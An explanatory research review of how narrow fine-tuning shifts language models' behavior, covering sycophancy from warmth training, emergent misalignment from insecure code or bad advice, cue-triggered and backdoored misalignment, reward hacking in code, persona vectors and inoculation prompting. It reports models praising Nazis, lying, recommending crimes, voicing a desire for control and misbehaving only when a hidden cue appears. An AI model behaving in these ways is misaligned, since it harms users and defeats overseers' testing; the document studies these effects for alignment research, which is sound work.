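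The result is less surprising if the two behaviors are similar. The training responses validated the user, and agreeing with a user's mistake is an extreme form of validation. Some sycophancy may therefore be part of the trained behavior, much as walking far and walking steadily are both parts of a cricket's general activity. The errors on plain trivia questions are harder to explain this way because the user states no belief to validate. Alternatively, the rewriting may have removed some corrections or warnings despite the instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of the rewritten responses against the originals.

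Researchers also disagree about how far the side effects extend. In the Nature study, warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful content. Cheung and Yang suspected that the design of the training data might be responsible, so they tested examples in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming answer. If changing the examples can prevent the side effect, the link between warmth and weaker safety is not fixed.

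### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is harder to explain by similarity between the two behaviors. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with human values or with what the developers intended.

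They measured it mainly with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model made for programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This second control suggests that the effect depends on what the answers imply about the assistant, which behaves maliciously when it slips flaws into someone's program unasked but not when it supplies them for a lesson.

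Many kinds of training data besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated questions in eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. With the help of GPT-4o, they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each subject. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

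*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar results for three models fine-tuned separately on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 questions outside the subject of their training, eight times each, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of their answers were misaligned.

The training examples might have caused the broader misbehavior, since a model told to give wrong answers wrote them, possibly in a malicious tone. Wang and colleagues addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in four domains and again found broad misalignment in many of them. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could not simply have copied a malicious style. They conclude that misalignment may be easy to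 bring about because the model already contains a representation of it.

The o3-mini models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as a different character, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and secure code otherwise. The broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong with the model.

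Dubiński and colleagues found that this can happen even if nobody plants a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers in various proportions. They then asked the models the eight open-ended questions, both alone and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the conversation look somewhat like the insecure-code examples.

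| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, question alone | GPT-4o, with coding cue | GPT-4.1, question alone | GPT-4.1, with coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The rate was 4.3 percent for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

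In some sticklebacks, boldness and aggression were correlated only after the fish had lived with trout, so a biologist who tested them only in safe water would miss the link. Similarly, a developer who tests a language model only with ordinary questions may miss a link between behaviors that depends on a cue from training.

The same study casts doubt on the educational control in the original experiment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and found significant misalignment when their questions included cues from those examples, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The innocent explanation in the training requests seems to have hidden the misalignment rather than prevented it.

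### Training on personality questionnaires

Psychologists use the term "Dark Triad" for three related antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. For *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on questionnaires that measure these traits in people. They paired each statement with the answer that indicates the trait most strongly, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements. They trained seven models separately on each of eight sets, including sets with the opposite answers, which produced 56 fine-tuned models.

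They tested the models on a different questionnaire, which shares no statements with the training sets and scores each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average scores rose above those of the original models.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |

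Training on any one of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy raised all three, and training on narcissism raised the other two more than it raised narcissism. The breeders' formula for a genetic correlation gives a rough measure of how closely the traits are linked. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy by 1.70 / 1.49 = 1.14 points for each point of Machiavellianism, and training on psychopathy raised Machiavellianism by 1.23 / 1.42 = 0.87 points for each point of psychopathy. The square root of the product of these two ratios is 0.99, close to a perfect link. The formula gives 0.81 for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 0.80 for narcissism and psychopathy.

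These figures are based on averages, and individual models' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3 points. The scale also stops at 5, and the questionnaires on the three traits cover similar things. People who score high on one trait also tend to score high on the others. Models fine-tuned on the opposite answers scored lower than the originals on all three traits.

Training also shifted behavior on other tasks. In dilemmas where causing harm is unacceptable both by moral rules and because of its results, the original models endorsed the harmful action 22 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for models trained on all three traits. The trained models also told more lies that benefited them at another player's expense, averaging 1.44 in three opportunities compared with 1.03 for the original models. These were choices in short written scenarios, so they are weaker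 evidence of what the models would do in real use.

### Overlapping gradients

One explanation for these side effects is that the behaviors share mechanisms inside the model, so training that changes one also changes the other. A simplified description of a training step shows how this could work.

Suppose we can measure two behaviors, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and that each changes smoothly as the weights change. The gradient of a behavior is the direction in which to move the weights to increase that behavior fastest. Call the two gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂. If a small training step moves the weights along *g*₁, the changes in the two behaviors are approximately

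Δ*b*₁ = η (*g*₁ · *g*₁) and Δ*b*₂ = η (*g*₁ · *g*₂),

where η is the size of the step. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The second behavior therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between the gradients. If they are at right angles, the overlap is zero and there is no side effect. If the overlap is negative, the second behavior declines.

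A model with only two weights is enough for an example. Let *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and measure changes in units of the step size. A step along *g*₁ raises the first behavior by 1 and the second by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. To hold the second behavior where it is, the trainer has to remove the part of the step that points along *g*₂:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

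This step leaves the second behavior unchanged, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, and it raises the first by 0.64.

Both results, 0.6 and 0.64, match those for the female spiders with a genetic covariance of 0.6, because the arithmetic is the same. If a trainer pushes on the two behaviors with strengths β₁ and β₂, the behaviors change by β₁ + 0.6β₂ and 0.6β₁ + β₂. This is Lande's equation with gradient overlaps in place of the G matrix.

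This is an analogy, and the numbers are invented. The G matrix describes inherited variation within a population, while gradient overlap is a property of one model at one moment. The calculation also holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights change. An overlap measured at the start of fine-tuning may not predict the result after thousands of steps, just as a G matrix can become out of date as a population evolves.

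The example nonetheless suggests that training a model to be warm while holding its accuracy fixed should be slower but still work, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The step in the example has a length of 0.8, shorter than the original. If the trainer lengthens it to 1, the first behavior rises by 0.8 instead of 0.64, which recovers part of the lost progress.

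The overlap doesn't explain why behaviors such as insecure coding and praise for Nazis would depend on the same weights. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a discussion of research on personality in language models, offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model could learn to write insecure code by changing only how it writes code, or by shifting toward a generally malicious character that would write such code anyway. The shift is the easier change if pretraining has already built a representation of that character. Fine-tuning can act much like adding the same fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals in every conversation, which would affect far more than code.

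### Persona vectors

To test whether such a representation exists, researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for finding "persona vectors", directions in the activations that correspond to a character trait. They applied it to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They tested models including the open models Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to The Decoder.

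*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the method for sycophancy and hallucination and describes its steps. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that asks it to be helpful. Another model judges whether each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that do not match their instruction. For each layer, they average the activations over the answers that show the trait and subtract the average over the other answers. The difference is the persona vector for that layer.

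Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in ordinary ones. The sycophancy vector is the difference, (2, 0). If fine-tuning on something else moves the average for ordinary questions to (1.5, 1.4), the model has moved 0.5 along the sycophancy direction, a quarter of the way to the sycophantic average. The change of 0.4 in the second activation doesn't count toward this shift, because the sycophancy vector is zero there.

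Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. They also steered the model by changing its activations directly. *Where is the Mind?* reports that adding a persona vector brought out misaligned behavior and subtracting it suppressed that behavior.

Steering resembles the testosterone implants in the male juncos, since researchers raise one internal signal and watch several behaviors change. The implants showed that extra testosterone can reduce feeding, but not that natural differences in feeding come from testosterone. Steering likewise shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that fine-tuning produces the behavior through that direction. Linking steering to fine-tuning also requires the separate finding that fine-tuning moves a model along the same direction. The way researchers find the vector adds some uncertainty,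 because a model told to be evil may produce a theatrical evil that differs from the misbehavior of a model fine-tuned on bad code.

Some evidence suggests that these directions exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed them through pretraining and found that they change most early on and keep changing afterward. What the persona vectors represent also changed. Sadism became more prominent in the "evil" persona early in its development, and indirect forms of sycophancy declined steadily.

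### Persona features

Chen and colleagues had to choose the traits in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for whatever had changed inside GPT-4o when it became misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent any pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining because they expected the relevant features to have formed then, and obtained 2.1 million features.

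The researchers gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They steered the original model with each of about 1,000 promising features to see which caused misalignment, and kept the ten that did so most strongly while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

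Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features by looking at the texts that activated each one most. The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safety training by having it play a role. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, along with their other habits.

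The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. This was partly expected, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in misaligned models. The feature also passed a harder test by revealing a problem before misalignment became visible. When 5 percent of the training data was insecure code or wrong health advice, the feature was already much more active, although the models scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment became visible only at 25 percent wrong health advice or 75 percent insecure code.

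According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, steering away from the persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in the one fine-tuned on bad legal information. Steering the original model toward the feature strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes also made its answers incoherent or cut them short.

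The features also controlled different behaviors. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Several partly independent features fit these results better than one shared mechanism, which should produce much the same mixture after any training. Similarly, one hormone can affect tissues differently because their receptors differ.

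Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most and found several that could realign misaligned models when the researchers increased them. Many of these features caused little misalignment when the researchers reduced them in the original model. Losing a helpful feature may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it.

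A small amount of further training can reverse the visible effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned, and about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent. But after Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, the models could still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the insecure code. Measuring persona features on ordinary questions could also miss this misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the main features also stood out when they measured activity on the fine-tuning examples, which would be a safer check for a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts.

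## Whether the shifts in language models reflect shared machinery or learned combinations

A model that becomes malicious after training on insecure code must contain a link between writing such code and acting maliciously, but that link could have several origins. The simplest is that the training examples reward both behaviors. If every friendly answer in a data set also agrees with the user, training for friendliness also trains the model to agree. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the adaptive account, in which selection favors the combination itself.

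A link could also come from the pretraining text. If the people and fictional characters in that text who do one thing also tend to do another, a model will predict the text better by expecting the two together. Such a correlation across people is a behavioral syndrome in the ordinary sense. A model could therefore learn about human syndromes, such as the one among the Dark Triad traits, and reproduce a whole syndrome when a developer trains it on just one of the traits.

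The remaining possibility is that two behaviors depend on the same weights whatever the text contains, because a model reuses its parts for many purposes. This would resemble pleiotropy and would suit the constraint account best. Each origin suggests a different remedy:

| Origin of the link | What should prevent the side effect |
|---|---|
| The training examples reward both behaviors | Rewriting the examples so that they show only one |
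| Pretraining text pairs the behaviors | Changing the text, or changing what the examples suggest about the character giving the answers |
| The behaviors share weights whatever the text contains | Training against the side effect, which should slow the learning of the wanted behavior |

### Creating a link with documents

Pretraining text is so vast that researchers can rarely trace a link between behaviors back to it. Hahm and colleagues therefore created links themselves by inventing three characters with two behaviors each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien that studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends for it.

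For each character, a Google model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with about as many words of ordinary web text and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the next word, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviors, such as naming the owl as a favorite animal. To measure each behavior, they asked ten questions ten times each and had another model judge the answers.

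The documents alone left both behaviors at or near zero. Fine-tuning alone produced only the behavior in the examples, so a model trained on owls showed no preference for acacias. When the fine-tuning followed the documents, the untrained behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers across the three characters and both models. For example, models fine-tuned only to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say their goal was to subjugate humanity. The rates were nearly the same when two other models judged the same answers.

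The effect was also fairly specific. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on one of the character's own behaviors brought out the other in 49 to 93 percent of answers, but fine-tuning on a similar behavior brought it out in at most 10 percent. The table shows how often the untrained behavior appeared in that model under other conditions, all after training on the documents.

| | Acaciawl (prefers acacias) | Quanquer (wants to conquer humanity) | Ducky (urges users to drop friends) |
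|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a similar behavior | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 0% (a teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) |
| An instruction to show the character's other behavior, without fine-tuning | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steering toward the character's other behavior, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| The same steering with the overlap removed, best setting | 70% | 80% | 60% |

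The specificity is less impressive for Acaciawl than it looks, because the instructions for writing its documents included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal to the owl also prefers another tree to the acacia. A model fine-tuned on cats or eagles had therefore been trained on text that counted against acacias. The effect was also specific for Quanquer and Ducky, whose instructions contained no such rule.

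The links did not always work in both directions. Training the model to prefer acacias made it prefer owls in 100 percent of answers, and training it to pursue conquest produced the interest in quantum mechanics in 97 percent. But training it to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which discouraged friendships in a plain voice, may have pushed the model away from the duck's style.

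The experiment shows that text can create a link even when fine-tuning doesn't reward the combination. It doesn't show how many real side effects arise this way. Half of the words in the first stage of training concerned a single character, which would rarely happen in ordinary pretraining text. The reported error ranges reflect repeated answers from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in realistic pretraining.

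### Links that form chains

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether links can combine. For each character, they added 1,000 documents that paired its untrained behavior with a new one, without naming the character. In these documents, the favorite city of those who prefer acacias is Gumi, South Korea, and those who seek to conquer humanity want someone to build a vast structure around the star Polaris. An adviser who discourages friendships recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, to cause trouble between them.

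No document paired the new behavior with the one the researchers would later train. They had a model check all 8,098 documents for this, and they read the one it would not process. The model trained on owls nonetheless named Gumi as its favorite city in every answer. The rates for the other two characters were 71 percent (the Polaris project) and 64 percent (the whisky).

Genetic correlations need not carry over in this way. If boldness and aggression have a correlation of 0.6, and so do aggression and activity, the correlation between boldness and activity can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. A chain that works for all three characters therefore suggests that the model does more than add up pairwise overlaps. Fine-tuning on owls may bring out a whole character, including anything the model has learned about characters of that kind.

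The steering experiments support the same conclusion. Hahm and colleagues used the method behind persona vectors to find a direction in the model's activations for each behavior. When they steered the model along the owl direction, it began to prefer acacias. This might have happened because the two directions overlap, so they removed the part of the owl direction that pointed along the acacia direction. If the owl direction were (3, 1) and the acacia direction (0, 2), for example, this would leave (3, 0). Steering along what remained still made the model prefer acacias.

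A simple overlap at one layer therefore cannot fully explain the link. Later layers might turn a signal for owls into one for the whole character, though Hahm and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Their method also finds only one direction per behavior, so removing it may leave other signals for acacias in place. The rates are the best from all 32 layers at several strengths, with only ten answers at each setting. Chance alone probably does not explain them, because the same search in a model that had not seen the documents never produced the untrained behavior.

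The researchers also prevented the side effect by training the model, before fine-tuning it on owls, to be less likely to express a love of acacias. The fine-tuning still produced the trained behavior in 98 to 100 percent of answers, while the untrained behavior stayed at zero for all three characters. This counts against a strong constraint, because the model learned one behavior without the other. But the earlier training may have suppressed the preference for acacias without breaking its link to owls, just as making a fish unable to fight would not show that its boldness and aggression are unlinked. The method also requires researchers to know the side effect in advance.

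### Which character would give this answer?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic offer a general explanation for links between behaviors that models learn from text, and they credit many earlier writers with the idea. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what many different people and characters would write. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user, so each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who adds security flaws to another person's program unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more malicious.

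This could also explain a stranger case, which Betley and other colleagues called "weird generalization" in 2025. According to Hahm and colleagues, fine-tuning models on outdated bird names made them behave more broadly as if they belonged to the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention a model that said there were 38 American states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The bird names and the number of states are related only through the kind of person who would write both.

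As an invented example of this inference, suppose that a model gives a probability of 98 percent that the Assistant is helpful, 1.5 percent that it is careless and 0.5 percent that it is malicious. A helpful assistant includes an unrequested security flaw in 2 percent of its answers, a careless one in 40 percent and a malicious one in 80 percent. After each flawed answer, the model multiplies each character's probability by that character's rate of flawed answers, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

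| Flawed answers in training | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 27% | 73% |

If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might supply it 90 percent of the time. The answers would then not distinguish between them, so the probabilities would not change. This fits the finding that asking for insecure code for educational purposes seemed to prevent emergent misalignment.

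However, most answers from the models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data were not misaligned, although the arithmetic implies that thousands of flawed answers would make the malicious character almost certain. Either a malicious character often answers normally, or fine-tuning changes a model less thoroughly than the example implies. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strictest version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, too strong for the evidence.

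Marks and colleagues cite evidence from inside models that training reuses existing representations. Features that researchers find in a pretrained model usually still work after later training. One study found that a direction separating the Assistant from other characters existed before the model was trained as an assistant, and that the direction seemed to represent helpful human professionals at that stage. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse with vertebrate forelimbs, in which evolution adapted the same bones for different uses instead of building new ones. They also note that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding mostly the reused kind.

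An account based on characters can accommodate the failure of the link in Ducky's case. Selecting the character should bring out both of its behaviors, but an answer that discourages friendship in an ordinary voice is poor evidence for a character that always talks like a rubber duck. This explanation came after the result, however, and nobody has tested it separately.

If models learn links between behaviors from text, developers should be able to create the links they want by choosing what models train on. Hahm and colleagues cite work by Li and others (2026) on "model spec midtraining", in which a model trains on documents that describe how it should behave. This training helped later fine-tuning generalize as the developers intended. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result from pretraining, where adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems shifted the finished assistant's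 behavior in the same direction.

Links of this kind only partly fit either biological account. During pretraining, associating malice with sabotage helps a model predict text, so training favors the association, which fits the adaptive account. During fine-tuning, the same association can produce behavior that nobody wants, which looks like a constraint. Linkage disequilibrium in animals can also be favored at first and harmful later, but recombination then wears it away.

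### Why a narrow change is harder to learn

When a model learns to give bad financial advice, the misalignment spreads to other behavior. One reason may be that a general change is easier to learn than one limited to financial advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues showed this in 2026 by measuring how efficient and how stable the general and narrow solutions are.

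A small example shows how a general change can be more efficient. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad financial advice is 3*g* + *f* and its tendency to give bad medical advice is 3*g* + *m*, where the weight *g* affects advice on every subject, *f* affects only finance, and *m* affects only medicine. All three weights start at zero, and fitting the training examples requires 3*g* + *f* = 1.

- The smallest change that satisfies the examples is *g* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, with a total length of 0.32. It also raises bad medical advice to 0.9, although no example concerns medicine.
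- The smallest change that also keeps bad medical advice at zero is *g* = 0.16, *f* = 0.53 and *m* = −0.47. Its length is 0.73, more than twice as great.

In a model this simple, ordinary training from zero finds the smallest change, which is the general solution. A trainer can reach the narrow solution only by adding examples of good medical advice. The gradients of the two behaviors overlap by 0.9, so each step that holds medicine fixed makes only 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the usual progress on finance. A trait with a genetic correlation of 0.9 with another would have the same autonomy. *Anolis* lizards, which diversified in the direction with the most genetic variation, are a rough parallel.

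Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial examples at least as well and was much better aligned on other subjects. The small differences they saw shrank as they asked more questions.

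A schedule changes the path of training, but it doesn't penalize bad advice on other subjects. In the small example, any schedule that starts from zero and fits the financial data would lead to the same general solution. So failing to find a narrow solution is weak evidence that none exists.

The same study has more direct evidence of shared machinery. Zhang and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the narrow training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. The overlap was greater for test questions whose activations had resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Narrow training thus seems to alter something the model uses for many kinds of question. The result doesn't show whether that common part came from pretraining text or whether any model of this kind would have one.

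*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with synthetic data, in which tasks in five domains each have an aligned and a misaligned kind of answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers in one domain and measured how far misalignment spread to the others. It spread much further for tasks that the model had originally learned well. Learning a task well may produce a general skill that fine-tuning can alter in all domains at once, while learning it poorly may produce less that is shared across domains. The comparison involved only six tasks, so some other difference between easy and hard tasks could be responsible.

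### Training two behaviors apart

Trying to separate the behaviors is a stricter test of the constraint account. In 2025, two groups published a method for this, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. It involves requesting the unwanted behavior during training and leaving the request out afterward.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction before each example telling the model always to speak Spanish. When tested without that instruction, the new model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

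The method works because training pushes hardest on what the model does not yet do. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time and in capitals 1 percent of the time. The push on each habit is proportional to one minus its probability, so it starts at 0.99 for both. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 95 percent, the push on Spanish falls to 0.05, while the push on capitals stays at 0.99.

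A breeder could do something similar by using hormone implants to make every bird in a flock equally aggressive. Breeding from the largest and most aggressive birds would then select only for size, so aggression would rise over generations only if genes for size also raised it.

The harder case is emergent misalignment, in which the training examples do not show the broad behavior. Tan and colleagues used three data sets that cause it: insecure code, answers that exploit a scoring system instead of doing the task, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In each case, training with an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment afterward. The models still showed the narrow behavior without the instruction. For example, they wrote insecure code but rarely gave malicious answers to other questions.

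This result is the strongest evidence here against a firm constraint. If producing insecure code required the same machinery as malice, removing one should have weakened the other. The instruction had to describe the right behavior, since a similar one that mentioned writing code but not errors had no effect. This suggests that the link depends on what the training examples imply about the assistant, as Marks and colleagues argue.

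The case of the odd tastes is harder to explain by the usual character of people who express them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats unpopular opinions as a sign of ill will, and the success of the instruction about malice supports this. But someone who likes bad music is not obviously malicious, so unusual answers may also weaken the assistant's ordinary habits more broadly.

Tan and colleagues tested whether learned associations can make the method work by first teaching a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. They then repeated the training on Spanish answers in capitals, but told the model only that it was Bob. This kept it from learning Spanish about as well as directly asking for Spanish did. Telling it that it was Alice did less to keep it from learning to write in capitals. A name that the model had learned to associate with a behavior could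 therefore replace a direct request for that behavior, though not reliably.

### Praise, agreement and cheating

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on training data that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that passed the one test shown in the question but failed on other inputs. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. When the training prompts asked for such answers, the model learned to cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tried, it solved more than it had before any training, although every training example was a cheat.

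Another experiment, which bears on the link between warmth and sycophancy, trained the small model Gemma 2B on mathematics problems in which the user proposed an answer that was always correct. Each training response praised the user before working through the problem. As a result, the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy. Telling it during training to praise the user reduced the praise it later gave, but mostly left the sycophancy unchanged or increased it.

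Praise and agreement therefore responded to different instructions, although the examples had rewarded them together. Some of the sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models might separate from their friendliness in the same way, but no one has tested this. The result for praise and agreement comes from a small model and one kind of problem, and changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction greatly weakened that instruction's effect.

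Instructions that most strongly brought out the unwanted behavior before training usually worked best. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behavior and how well it worked was 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for cheating in one of the models, 0.69 for abusive replies on a discussion site and 0.90 for a task in which restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. We would expect this if the method works by removing the pressure to learn the behavior. Wichers and colleagues also report that the developer has to know the bad habit in advance, that early experiments suggested the protection weakens with longer training, and that two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

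### Separation that holds only in some settings

The behaviors may be less separate than the models' answers to ordinary questions suggest. Tan and colleagues found that the inoculated models could still give misaligned answers after an instruction about the security of their code. That instruction did not appear in training and did not ask for malice.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on three data sets: insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the character of Hitler. It removed misalignment on the standard questions in all three, but the instruction used in training then triggered the misalignment again. Harmless instructions of a similar form could also trigger it, as could some with the opposite meaning. Inoculation may therefore confine the link to certain contexts instead of breaking it.

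According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where reward hacking is a concern. MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic had found a model whose misalignment appeared only in certain contexts after further safety training. Reinforcement learning differs from the experiments above in that the model usually learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each of these conditions separately in fine-tuning on the obvious lies. Both changes reduced the hidden misalignment, but neither eliminated it.

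### Losing safety training

Some of the broad misalignment may come from the loss of safety training rather than from links between particular behaviors. Developers usually train a model to be safe late in its development, and further training on almost anything can erode what it learned last. Zhang and colleagues note that even harmless examples can make a model somewhat less safe. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions, using the most upvoted answers in one set and the most downvoted in another. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

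If good answers also cause misalignment, part of the effect must come from something other than the harmfulness of the examples. A model that loses its safety training might fall back on habits from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they gave the same questions to models before any assistant training and after narrow fine-tuning. On the larger sets of questions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.30, which accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. Questions that the pretrained model answered badly were therefore somewhat more likely to get bad answers after fine-tuning. Features of the original model's activations predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in scores.

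Erosion may happen because the model no longer receives the examples that had suppressed the bad behavior. It is neither an adaptation nor a constraint in the usual sense, because no training favored the bad behavior and no shared part forced it to change along with the trained one.

Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as stable as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the training data strongly affected it. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A side effect that depends on such details is poor evidence for a fixed link, although a real link might also appear only under particular conditions.

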